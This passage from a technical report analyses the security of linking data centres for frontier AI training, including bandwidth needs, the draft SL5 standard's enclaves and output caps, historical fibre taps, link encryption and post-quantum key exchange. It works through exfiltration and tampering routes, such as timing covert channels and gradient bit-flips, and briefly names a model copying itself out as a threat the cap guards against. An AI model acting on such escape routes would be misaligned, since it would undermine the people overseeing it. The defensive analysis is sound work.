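| 9 billion | 8 | 24 | none | about equal on benchmarks | Decoupled DiLoCo Team |
| 10 billion | 2 | 30 | none | loss 0.2% lower | Charles and colleagues |
| 10 billion (INTELLECT-1) | up to 14 | 100 | 8-bit | no matched run | Lidin and colleagues |
| 72 billion | up to 20 | 30 | 146-fold | no matched run | Lidin and colleagues |

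The longest intervals were tested on the smallest models. The largest matched comparison used a model with a hundredth of the example run's parameters and H = 30. At that interval, the example run would need 53 Gbit/s without compression. The figures of 16 and 4 Gbit/s are therefore extrapolations. They are reasonable for two sites, given how small the penalty was at 4 billion parameters, but a company that built its data centres around them without a larger test would be taking a risk. In April 2026 Douillard still described tightly synchronised training as "highly effective for today's state-of-the-art models", which suggests Google had not yet needed to replace it.

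### Reinforcement learning and stale weights

All these experiments concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. *DORA* (2026) divides each reinforcement learning step into three stages. The model generates answers to a set of problems, other software scores the answers, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely.

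Generating answers takes a lot of computing but does not require gradients, so a company can do it at a different site from the training. Traffic between the sites is then very lopsided, because the generating site must receive fresh copies of the weights but sends back mainly text, along with the probability the model gave to each token.

Suppose the trainer in the example run produces a new version of the weights every 10 minutes from 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. At 8 bytes per token, the answers come to 0.8 GB every 10 minutes, or about 11 Mbit/s. Sending every new version of the weights the other way would take 27 Gbit/s.

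A slower link means that the generating site works with older weights. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each answer according to how its probability has changed:

weight of an answer = its probability under the current model / its probability under the model that wrote it

But these ratios quickly become extreme. If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 21,000, and that one answer can outweigh the rest of the batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies such large ratios as a reason stale answers make training noisier.

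The most direct measurements are in *GAC* (2026), which compares runs that differ only in how many versions old the weights are. Training was stable with fresh weights. It collapsed at about step 220 with weights 8 versions old, around step 150 with weights 16 versions old, and around step 130 with weights 32 versions old. None of the collapsed runs recovered. A short test could easily miss the collapse, since the run with weights 8 versions old looked healthy for more than 200 steps.

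Training can tolerate more delay if the developer lowers the learning rate. According to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), which studies a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the largest safe learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the interval between weight refreshes. Refreshing the weights half as often therefore means roughly halving the learning rate, and even that sometimes only postpones the collapse. The trainer can also discard answers that are too old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that limiting the lag made models improve faster, and attributed the lag to the time an answer takes to generate and the time it then waits for the trainer.

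The time it takes to send the weights over a long-distance link adds to their lag. If the company sent only every fourth version, a 6.7 Gbit/s link would be fast enough, but each transfer would take 40 minutes. The weights would be four versions old when they arrived and eight versions old when the next set replaced them. In *GAC*, training collapsed at a lag of eight versions. With the full 27 Gbit/s, the weights would never be more than about two versions old, not counting the time spent generating and waiting.

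Pre-training with DiLoCo tolerates 100 steps between exchanges because each site computes its gradients from its own current weights, so the gradients always match the model they update. Reinforcement learning can fail with a lag of 8 because, when a remote site generates the answers, the trainer updates the model using answers from an older version.

The lopsided traffic helps security at the generating site, which needs an outgoing connection of only 11 Mbit/s. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 17 days to send out 2 TB. The training site cannot limit its outgoing traffic this way, because it must repeatedly send the complete weights over the link.

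## The draft SL5 standard: encrypted links between sites, but not between weight enclaves

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 and the draft standard that followed it both aim to stop model-sized transfers, which multi-site training normally depends on. The draft allows encrypted links between a company's sites for most research work, but it confines systems that handle the weights to enclaves, each with a hard limit on outgoing data.

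### RAND's isolated network

RAND did not think standard products and methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so its SL5 benchmark isolates the stored weights. To protect that isolation, a company meeting the benchmark strictly limits external connections to the network and disables most communication in hardware rather than in software settings. It also routinely inspects devices and supervises everyone who has access.

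RAND uses "isolation" to mean that the network is "disconnected from the external world". Two rooms 1,000 km apart might meet that description if they were connected only to each other and the company owned and guarded everything between them, but hardly if the fibre ran through a telecoms carrier's equipment. A second site also means a second copy of the weights, and RAND warns that securing one copy thoroughly does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

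### The Task Force and its draft

Thiergart, Tzfati and four colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. The Task Force is a project within a non-profit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart and colleagues drew on about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but note that these people don't necessarily endorse the draft.

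The draft has no legal force, and a company that chose to adopt it would have its own security chief certify its buildings. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so it adds instructions and values to existing controls rather than replacing them. The March 2026 text is version 0.1. Thiergart and colleagues updated the web edition on 4 June 2026 without changing the version number, and the edition's *Open Questions* page still has the March wording on long-distance links.

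### Two tiers

The draft has one set of rules for the SL5 Network as a whole and stricter ones for the weight enclaves inside it.

| | SL5 Network outside the enclaves | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Work | research, experiments, remote offices | training, running the model and anything else that touches the weights |
| Code | staff and AI models can run unreviewed code in confined environments | only tested and signed code, with no interactive programming |
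| Location | may span distant sites | one facility |
| Links | encrypted links between sites | no direct network connection to another enclave |
| Outgoing data | no cap between sites, and no connection to outside networks | hardware cap, with larger transfers on encrypted physical media |

Thiergart and colleagues envision a company whose models write and run their own research experiments. Reviewing every line of that code before it runs would badly slow the research, so the draft lets the experiments run outside the enclaves, where a malicious program would still have to get through another boundary to reach the weights. Both tiers need rooms built to the standards US agencies use for intelligence secrets.

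Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped too, but they use the term loosely, since new code and requests to the model enter an enclave over a network and the model's answers leave the same way.

Despite the ban on direct connections between enclaves, data could leave one enclave for the surrounding SL5 Network, cross an encrypted link to another site, and enter the enclave there. The draft requires physical media only for transfers that exceed the cap, which implies that smaller ones may use the network. Whether two enclaves could train a model together over this route therefore depends mainly on the size of the cap.

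### Two encryptors in a row

Every link between sites needs at least two inline encryptors in series, from different manufacturers. The second device encrypts the output of the first, and a matching pair at the other site removes the two layers in reverse order. An eavesdropper on the fibre has to break both layers, so a flaw in one manufacturer's firmware, hardware or key handling should not be enough to expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues take this requirement from the NSA's "Rule of Two" for protecting classified data with commercial products. The second layer adds much less protection if the devices share a flaw, or if the attacker has compromised both suppliers.

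The encryptors must use cryptographic modules validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard with four levels. At Level 3, a module must perform the cryptography correctly and resist physical tampering. The Level 3 requirement is deliberately stricter than the one for cloud services that sell to the US government. Validation covers the cryptographic module, but an encryptor also has management software and network ports that an attacker could exploit.

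### Alarmed conduit over 1,000 km

A protected distribution system encloses a cable in hardened conduit or a carrier fitted with alarms, to deter, delay or detect anyone who tries to reach it. US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets require this only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues require it for all enclave traffic that leaves a secured area, even if encrypted. The extra protection makes sense against an OC5 attacker, who might otherwise record the traffic and wait for a chance to obtain the keys.

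A company could dig a trench between two buildings on a campus and watch it. The draft's overview mentions "nearby connections" and gives a link between buildings as its example. But the rule itself has no distance limit, so read literally, it also covers enclave traffic going to a site 1,000 km away.

A conduit alarm is useful only if guards can reach the conduit quickly. The draft sets no response time for conduits, but for secured rooms it requires guards to respond within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked away and within 5 minutes if they are not. Guards driving at 60 km/h could cover 15 km in 15 minutes, so the route would need a post every 30 km, or about 33 posts. A 5-minute response would require about 100. Long fibres also need amplifiers, typically every 80 km or so, and these would have to be in protected buildings. A company could not simply rent existing fibre, because little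 of it is likely to run in alarmed conduit.

If the rule covers only nearby connections, the draft requires no physical protection for most of a long route, and security there depends entirely on the encryptors.

### Why the cap rules out a training link

Even with perfect conduit, the cap on outbound data would still apply. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how many bits can leave an enclave each second. The cap would hold even if nobody noticed a theft in progress, and it would work equally well against a foreign agency, a disloyal employee or a model trying to copy itself out.

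The experts RAND interviewed had disagreed about limits of this kind. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to it. The disagreement is easier to understand if answering questions and training are considered separately. A model answering questions sends out text, which is tiny compared with its weights, whereas a model in training has to send out updates.

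To set the cap, a company first decides how long a thief should need to get the whole model out. If this time is T, then:

cap = size of the weights / T

If the sites exchange an update every t seconds, each enclave must send data at this rate:

rate needed = size of an update / t

An uncompressed update is as large as the weights, so the two sizes cancel out:

rate needed / cap = T / t

Suppose the company in the example run wants a theft to take at least a year, or about 31.6 million seconds. The weights come to 16 terabits, so the cap is about 0.5 Mbit/s. Synchronising every 1,000 seconds needs 16 Gbit/s, which is about 31,600 times the cap. Even one exchange a day needs 185 Mbit/s, or 365 times the cap. The sites would have to wait a year between exchanges to stay within it.

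This ratio does not depend on the size of the model. With ten times as many weights, the company could raise the cap tenfold, but the updates would also be ten times as large. The higher cap would only leave more room for traffic that does not grow with the model, such as text.

The company could accept a shorter T. If T were 30 days, the cap would be about 6 Mbit/s, and a daily exchange would exceed it by a factor of 30 instead of 365. But a thief who stayed hidden for a month would then have the whole model, and training runs can last several months.

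### What compression changes

If compression makes an update c times smaller than the weights, the ratio falls to T / (c × t). The factor c is 4 for 4-bit changes and about 73 for SparseLoCo. The table shows the needed rate as a multiple of a one-year cap.

| Time between exchanges | No compression | 4-bit changes | SparseLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.2 million | 790,000 | 43,000 |
| 1,000 seconds | 31,600 | 7,900 | 430 |
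| 1 day | 365 | 91 | 5 |
| 1 week | 52 | 13 | 0.7 |

Only a weekly exchange with SparseLoCo fits under the cap. The example run completes about 60,000 steps in a week, but the longest interval between exchanges in the DiLoCo experiments was 2,000 steps, on a very small model. Averaging the sites' changes after 60,000 steps might be useless.

A thief can also use compression. A model whose weights are rounded to 4 bits often works nearly as well, and at 0.5 Mbit/s those weights would take three months to steal instead of a year. To make the theft take a year again, the company would have to cut the cap to a quarter, and the weekly exchange would then be about three times too large. If malware sent half of the weights from each of the two enclaves, the theft would take half as long, so the company would have to halve both caps again.

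Even a weekly update that fit under the cap would be a problem. The cap is meant to let small outputs leave while keeping the weights in. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes covered models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and they call for other controls where the assumption fails. It fails for training updates. An eavesdropper who could rebuild the model from them could do so using only the company's permitted traffic, without exceeding the cap.

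Reinforcement learning comes closer to meeting the cap, but only for traffic leaving the site that generates answers. In the earlier illustration, that site sends about 11 Mbit/s, which is 21 times the one-year cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing outputs before they leave the enclave, for example by stripping out the model's reasoning or sending only aggregate results. That works for a researcher who wants to know how an experiment went, but training requires the complete answers. The training site sends fresh weights every 10 minutes, which takes about 53,000 times the data rate its cap allows.

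Under the draft, such transfers therefore go by physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate, for example, that sites could run reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients on disks once a day.

### Treating two enclaves as one

A company might object that the cap is in the wrong place. If a fast link leads only to another enclave, malware that sends the weights over it has moved them to a building with the same guards and rules, but has not yet stolen them. On this view, the company should treat the two enclaves as one, leave the link between them uncapped, and cap only the exits to the rest of the SL5 Network.

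The objection is a good one if the encryption holds, but the cap, unlike encryption, still limits the damage when other defences have failed. Suppose an attacker has tapped the fibre, can defeat both encryptors, and has malware at one site that replaces an update with the weights. On the 1.6 Tbit/s link, the entire model would get out in 10 seconds. DiLoCo reduces the link's capacity a hundredfold, to 16 Gbit/s, but the model would still get out in 17 minutes, which is far less than a year.

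Encrypting the updates before they reach the boundary would strengthen the link. Thiergart and colleagues already require the AI chips within an enclave to verify each other's identity and encrypt everything they exchange. If the chips at both sites did the same over the long-distance link, an eavesdropper would have to get through their encryption as well as the two encryptors. An attacker who compromised a server next to the chips would also see only encrypted data.

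Current chips, however, do not fully meet the draft's requirements. Some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor, and commercial designs are generally not meant to withstand physical attacks. Chip designers need years to add the missing protections, so a company that wants them by 2028 or 2029 has to influence designs well before then.

The draft leaves open whether "long-distance network connections can be adequately secured against nation-state adversaries", and Thiergart and colleagues say new evidence may change the requirements. A convincing case for the encryptors could therefore lead to an exception for links between enclaves, but the cap would also have to change.

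### Other unsettled points

The draft leaves several other questions about links undecided:

- Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against OC5 attackers, or whether companies need Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies for classified data. They consider Type 1 the higher standard, but only the government and its contractors have access to it.
- The draft gives no figure for the cap. A company has to work one out from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so two companies could both follow the draft and choose very different values of T.
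- An encryptor that fails closed stops all traffic when it breaks, rather than letting data through unencrypted. This is the safe choice for secrecy, but the draft does not yet specify what spare equipment a link should have.
- The draft confines an enclave to one facility without settling whether a separate rack, room or building is enough to isolate it. The answer matters to companies whose campuses have several data centre buildings, since they may want to run all of them as one enclave.

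Two layers of encryption require four encryptors, two at each end of the link, and the link stops if any one fails. If each device works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link works 99.6% of the time and is down for about 35 hours a year. A spare chain of four devices would cut that to less than 10 minutes, provided the two chains never fail for the same reason. But it would double the number of devices an attacker could try to compromise. An attacker who had compromised only the spare chain could disable the main one and wait for the traffic to switch over. Training that synchronises rarely can cope with short outages, so a company that used it might reasonably choose fewer devices and more downtime.

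### Two other reviews of AI data centre security

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It found that none was designed for AI training and recommended overlays on existing catalogues such as SP 800-53, the approach Thiergart and colleagues also chose.

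The foundation's list of key gaps does not include links between sites, but two of the gaps apply to them. Training moves far more data between machines inside a data centre than conventional tools can inspect, and checkpoints are portable copies of the model. A link between sites sends that internal traffic outside the building, so it loses the physical protection that the network between the chips relies on. The traffic is also too large for perimeter defences, which normally depend on being able to inspect it.

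NIST briefly addresses multi-site training in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July 2026 and open for comment until 25 September. The analysis lists multi-site training as a threat and gives Microsoft's AI WAN as an example. It warns that joining data centres exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between the sites. This is a reasonable assumption for a company that rents capacity, but it overstates the risk for one that owns its fibre.

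The draft is much less demanding than the SL5 Task Force's. It does not cover national security systems, and companies may use it voluntarily. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can limit the data rate at their gateways, but they give no figures and do not consider how a limit would affect training across sites. None of their proposed solutions is specific to links between sites.

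Their general advice would still help. Under zero trust, each site would check every request, including those from the company's own machines, so a forged command would not succeed just because it arrived over private fibre. They also recommend confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted and isolated from the rest of the machine while working on it. This could protect the weights from a compromised server at either end. Neither measure would help if an eavesdropper on the route could decrypt a genuine update from a legitimate machine.

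NIST has not settled on a standard of its own for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for its July workshop (NIST, 2026) includes talks on the SL5 overlay (by Thiergart), a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from NIST's AI centre.

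## The taps on Google's and Yahoo's private fibre: what line encryption hides

In October 2013 the Washington Post revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centres. The programme, code-named MUSCULAR, is a well-documented case of states intercepting the kind of link that multi-site training needs. The article, *NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013), drew on interviews with officials and on documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

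DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013) cites a top-secret document from 9 January 2013 that reported around 181 million records collected over 30 days. The records ranged from details of who had emailed whom to text, audio and video. Google and Yahoo constantly copied users' data between data centres so that a failure at one would not lose it. Gellman and Soltani reported that Yahoo sometimes sent entire email archives, containing years of messages, in one transfer. A training site that sends a checkpoint to another site would expose the whole model to a tap in the same way.

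GCHQ held three to five days of intercepted traffic in a buffer, and NSA software decoded the special formats the two companies used internally. An AI company therefore shouldn't expect an unusual data format to protect its updates.

The agencies could read the traffic because the companies had not encrypted it. Google encrypted data between its users and its front-end servers, but treated the lines behind those servers as part of its premises. However, the fibre was private only in that other customers did not use it. A hand-drawn sketch on an NSA slide showed the public internet meeting Google's internal network, with a note that encryption ended at the server between them. The tap was outside the United States, and an unnamed telecoms operator gave the agencies access.

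Google said it was "outraged", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*. It had already begun encrypting the links. Within a week, a Google engineer wrote that the company now encrypted all the traffic shown in the slides. Yahoo promised in November to encrypt traffic between its data centres by the end of March 2014, and met that deadline. Large companies could evidently add encryption to existing links within months.

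### When the carrier is compromised

The company that operates a line may also be hacked. A suspected Chinese state group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine large US telecoms and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, which sells long-distance fibre capacity to cloud companies. Gallagher (2026) revealed in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had commissioned a report on the carriers in 2022. The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in their networks, and CISA withheld it from the public for four years.

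SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that Salt Typhoon compromised hundreds of companies. T-Mobile largely escaped, but only after months of searching. Its security chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system.

Foreign carriers' equipment is a related concern. According to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned companies had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

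Salt Typhoon sought phone records and intelligence on senior officials, and none of this reporting describes it reading a customer's encrypted private link. But the intrusions show that a company can't rely on its carrier to keep a capable state out, or to detect one quickly. So the encryption has to start and end on equipment that the AI company controls, and the carrier should never hold the keys.

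### Encrypting at three layers

A company can encrypt a link at any of three layers. With optical encryption, the device that puts data onto the fibre encrypts the contents of every transmission frame. MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames, the units in which neighbouring network devices exchange data. IPsec encrypts internet packets. When used to join sites, it usually wraps each packet inside a new one addressed from one encryptor to the other.

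| Layer | What a tap still sees | Added data | Fastest common equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | a continuous signal at a constant rate | usually none, since the tag fits in spare space | 400 Gbit/s or more per wavelength |
| Ethernet (MACsec) | hardware addresses, and the size and timing of frames | 24 to 32 bytes per frame | 400 and 800 Gbit/s ports |
| Internet (IPsec) | the addresses of the two encryptors, and the size and timing of packets | about 55 to 75 bytes per packet | 100 to 400 Gbit/s per device |

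MACsec normally protects one hop at a time, so a carrier's switch along the route would decrypt the data and encrypt it again. To avoid this, the company needs a line that carries its frames untouched from end to end. IPsec packets can cross any number of a carrier's routers without being decrypted.

The overhead of encryption hardly matters for training. MACsec adds about 0.4% to packets of 9,000 bytes, a common size inside data centres, and IPsec adds up to 0.8%. Using both would raise the example run's 1.6 Tbit/s to about 1.62 Tbit/s. Hardware encryptors typically add a few microseconds each, so the four that the draft SL5 standard requires would delay the data about as much as a few extra kilometres of fibre.

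The number of devices is a bigger drawback, because the company has to guard and inspect each one. The example run needs a 2.4 Tbit/s link if the exchange has to fit into two thirds of each step. That link would take seven 400 Gbit/s encryptors in parallel for each layer at each site, or 28 for two layers at two sites. With DiLoCo and 4-bit updates, the rate is 4 Gbit/s, and four modest devices are enough in total.

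### How a receiver detects tampering

All three kinds of equipment generally use AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, in a mode called GCM. AES turns a secret key and a packet number into a stream of bits that looks random, and the sender combines it with the data:

encrypted bit = data bit XOR stream bit

XOR gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The receiver generates the same stream and applies XOR again to recover the data.

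This step hides the data but does not protect it from changes. If an attacker flips one encrypted bit, the same bit of the data flips after decryption. In the common 2-byte number formats, the first bit is the sign, so an attacker who knows the layout of an update can reverse a gradient's sign without knowing its value. In the earlier example, sites A and B computed gradients of 0.3 and 0.1, and both lowered a weight from 0.5 to 0.498. If an attacker flipped the sign of site A's gradient on its way to site B, site B would average −0.3 and 0.1 and raise the weight to 0.501, so the two copies of the model would no longer match.

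Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a 128-bit tag to every packet. GCM divides the encrypted packet into blocks C₁ to Cₙ of 128 bits each and computes:

tag = C₁ × Hⁿ + C₂ × Hⁿ⁻¹ + … + Cₙ × H + mask

H is a secret number that depends on the key, the mask is different for every packet, and special arithmetic keeps every result at 128 bits. The full formula also covers the packet's header and length. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the packet if it does not match. An attacker who changes a block without knowing H has to guess the new tag. The example run sends about 22 million 9,000-byte packets per second in each direction. An attacker who tampered with all of them for a year would have at most about a one in 10²¹ chance of getting even one change accepted.

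The guarantee depends on never using a packet number twice with the same key. Two packets with the same number would be encrypted with the same bit stream, which reveals how their contents differ and can let an attacker work out H and forge tags. The original version of MACsec had 32-bit packet numbers, which the example run would use up in a little over three minutes on a single link. The sites would have to switch keys that often, so fast links use a later version with 64-bit numbers.

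A valid tag proves only that the sender had the key. If malware alters an update before encryption, the encryptor will give the altered version a valid tag.

### What a tap still reveals

Researchers have used the size and timing of encrypted packets to identify which websites people visit without decrypting the traffic, even when it passed through the anonymity network Tor, as described in *FLARE* (2025).

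*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to training. The system it describes uses packet sizes, directions and intervals to identify the broad type of model being trained and whether its data is text, audio or video. This is of little use against frontier developers, who rarely keep their choice of model type secret.

*LLMPrism* (2025) is closer to large-scale training. Its software analysed one minute of network records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, worked out which GPUs belonged to the same training job, and could reconstruct a job's timeline. But it relied on the operator's view of the network, which includes which machines are communicating. Someone tapping a link between sites would see only the combined traffic of all the machines, and IPsec or optical encryption would also hide the machines' addresses.

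They could still learn a fair amount about the example run. Bursts of 2 TB every 10 seconds show how long a step takes and suggest a model of about a trillion parameters. Pauses reveal failures, and a switch to lopsided traffic might mean that reinforcement learning has begun. This information doesn't help much in reconstructing the weights, but it could help an attacker decide when to steal a checkpoint or cut the cable.

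The remedy is to send data at a constant rate and fill the gaps with encrypted dummy traffic. Optical encryption does this automatically, because the frames keep flowing whether or not they carry data. IPsec and MACsec have both had optional modes for it since 2023. Constant-rate sending would waste little capacity in the example run, because its link is busy most of the time.

Constant-rate traffic also makes it harder for malware to signal to an outside accomplice through timing. If malware at one site could shift each burst slightly earlier or later, it could send one bit per step to someone watching the fibre. At that rate, leaking the weights would take about 5 million years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 43 minutes. A well-designed encryptor never exposes its keys to the servers behind it, so leaking the key this way is mainly a danger if the encryptor itself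 is compromised.

Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from cutting the cable, and authentication gives them a subtler way to stop the link. Someone with equipment on the line could corrupt one bit of every packet, and the receiver would discard them all because they would fail authentication. Corrupting only a few packets would force the sites to resend them, which could also slow a synchronous run.

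### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

Encrypting a link involves two kinds of cryptography. AES encrypts the bulk of the data with a key that both sites share. The sites first have to agree on that key, usually with public-key methods over the same fibre. Someone who records the link gets both the key exchange and the encrypted data. If they can break the exchange years later, they can recover the AES key and read everything sent under it, even if AES is still secure.

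Small numbers can show how Diffie–Hellman, the classic key exchange, works. Both sites publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Site A secretly picks 6, raises 5 to that power, and sends the remainder after division by 23, which is 8. Site B secretly picks 15, does the same calculation, and sends 19. Site A then raises 19 to the power of 6, and site B raises 8 to the power of 15. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19 but neither secret power. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the powers on an ordinary computer. Most current links use a variant based on elliptic curves, which needs much shorter numbers. A large enough quantum computer could break either version.

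The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2 December 2026). A state could probably store all the example run's traffic, especially if the run uses DiLoCo. If the sites agree on a new key every hour, the state would have to break 2,400 key exchanges to read all the traffic from a 100-day run, though it could skip a few and still get a close copy of the model.

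Weights probably need protection for less time than diplomatic or military secrets, because newer models are likely to overtake a frontier model within a few years. A thief who had to wait until 2040 for a quantum computer to decrypt the weights would gain little. Breaking the encryption during the training run, or a year after it, would be far more serious.

### AI results on ciphers and key exchange in 2026

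AI has made an early break of the key exchange more likely, while AES has held up well. AES scrambles each block of data in repeated rounds, 10 with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented an improved attack, found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, on a version of AES shortened to 7 of the 10 rounds. The attack affects no system in use, and a link that uses 256-bit keys has twice as many rounds as the attack covers. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) concluded that the attack posed no threat to AES, and thought it perhaps more significant that the model had found nothing stronger.

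RSA is a public-key method that older systems use to exchange keys and many current ones use for digital signatures, which prove a device's identity. Its security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors. The public record on the official challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number using an AI coding agent. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that an RSA key of that length is about as hard to break as a 74-bit key for a cipher like AES. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

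The agents adapted existing software to run on GPUs rather than finding new mathematics. Weis warned that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys, so a company should remove any old equipment that uses them. The usual minimum today is 2,048 bits, which NIST rates at 112 bits of security. On these figures, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take over 200 billion times as much work as factoring the 862-bit number.

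A more worrying result came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both companies' unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and urged everyone to move to them faster. Those standards replace public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, but not AES, so the weaknesses are probably in key exchange, signatures or both.

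*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat". But according to the joint statement, American labs are not the only ones doing research. If the weaknesses affect key exchange, a state that also finds them might be able to read recorded traffic without waiting for a quantum computer. A weakness only in signatures would not expose old recordings of links that use Diffie–Hellman, but it could let an attacker on the line impersonate each site to the other and read or change new traffic.

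### Replacing the key exchange

NIST's post-quantum standard for key exchange is ML-KEM. One site sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a fresh random secret that only the first site can decrypt. The security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. At the highest security level, the two messages are 1,568 bytes each, which is negligible next to a 2 TB update.

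ML-KEM is newer than the methods it replaces, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, also found by AI, for attacking some lattice problems of the kind ML-KEM relies on. The algorithm is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. A panel of outside cryptographers reviewed it in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against ML-KEM, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. But the computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected, and the panel thinks improvements are likely soon. The panel recommends using the highest security level, choosing equipment whose algorithms the owner can replace quickly, and combining methods that rely on different mathematics.

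A company that owns both ends of a link has another option. It can generate a random 256-bit key at one site and have a trusted courier carry it to the other. Both MACsec and IPsec accept such pre-shared keys. There is no key exchange on the fibre to record, and no known attack on AES-256 is practical even with a quantum computer. The drawback is that a thief who copies the pre-shared key can read all the traffic, including old recordings. The best approach is to mix several secrets:

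session key = hash(elliptic-curve secret, ML-KEM secret, pre-shared key)

A hash function scrambles its inputs irreversibly, so an eavesdropper needs all three secrets to get the session key. Pre-shared keys are easy to manage with two sites, but ten sites that all communicate directly would need 45 of them.

This also matters for the draft SL5 standard's two encryptors in a row. They must come from different manufacturers, but both may well use the same elliptic-curve key exchange, in which case one mathematical breakthrough would break both layers. A company could avoid this by using ML-KEM for one layer and only a couriered key for the other.

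With DiLoCo, the sites could even replace AES with a one-time pad, an extreme precaution in case an OC5 attacker can break AES with mathematics nobody else knows about. A one-time pad combines the data with a truly random key of the same length, and no advance in mathematics can break it if the sites never use any part of the key twice. Synchronous training would need 35 petabytes of key a day, which is hardly practical. With DiLoCo and 4-bit updates, a 100-day run would need about 290 disks of 30 TB at each site. A courier could deliver them before the run begins, so they would not slow training, and the sites could erase each part of the key after use. The sites would still need tags to detect tampering, and anyone who copied the disks could decrypt the traffic.

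US government deadlines should help an AI company buy suitable equipment. Under NSA rules, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030, as Otto reported. Neither rule binds an AI company, but both push manufacturers to offer these algorithms. Buyers still need to check that they can update a device's key exchange, because DiMolfetta reports an NSA warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

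### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution lets two sites agree on a key by sending single particles of light from one to the other. Anyone who measures the particles on the way disturbs them, so the sites compare a sample of their results and discard the key if there are too many errors.

Distance severely limits quantum key distribution. Good fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, or 200 decibels over 1,000 km, so only one photon in 10²⁰ would arrive. A source that sent a billion photons a second would deliver one about every 3,000 years. Physicists in China reached 1,002 km in 2023 with a variant in which both ends send light to a station in the middle. At the 0.0034 bits per second they achieved, one 256-bit key would take 21 hours. Commercial systems instead use relays, often about every 100 km. Each relay normally handles the key unencrypted, so a 1,000 km route would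 have about nine extra buildings where an attacker could steal the key.

The NSA does not recommend quantum key distribution for national security systems. It objects that relays add cost and give more insiders a chance to steal keys, and that the method needs special equipment that is hard to upgrade. It also objects that real devices fall short of the theory and are difficult to validate, and that an eavesdropper can block the link by disturbing the photons. Its most basic objection is that the method does not prove who is at the other end, so the sites still need signatures or a pre-shared key. A company that has already sent a key by courier can use that key for encryption too, and would gain little from the quantum equipment.

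## Classified government networks: secret data over leased lines

For decades, the US government has sent military and intelligence secrets over shared and commercial telecoms lines, assuming that foreign states record the traffic. This is the closest precedent for a long-distance link at SL5, because the attackers are largely the same.

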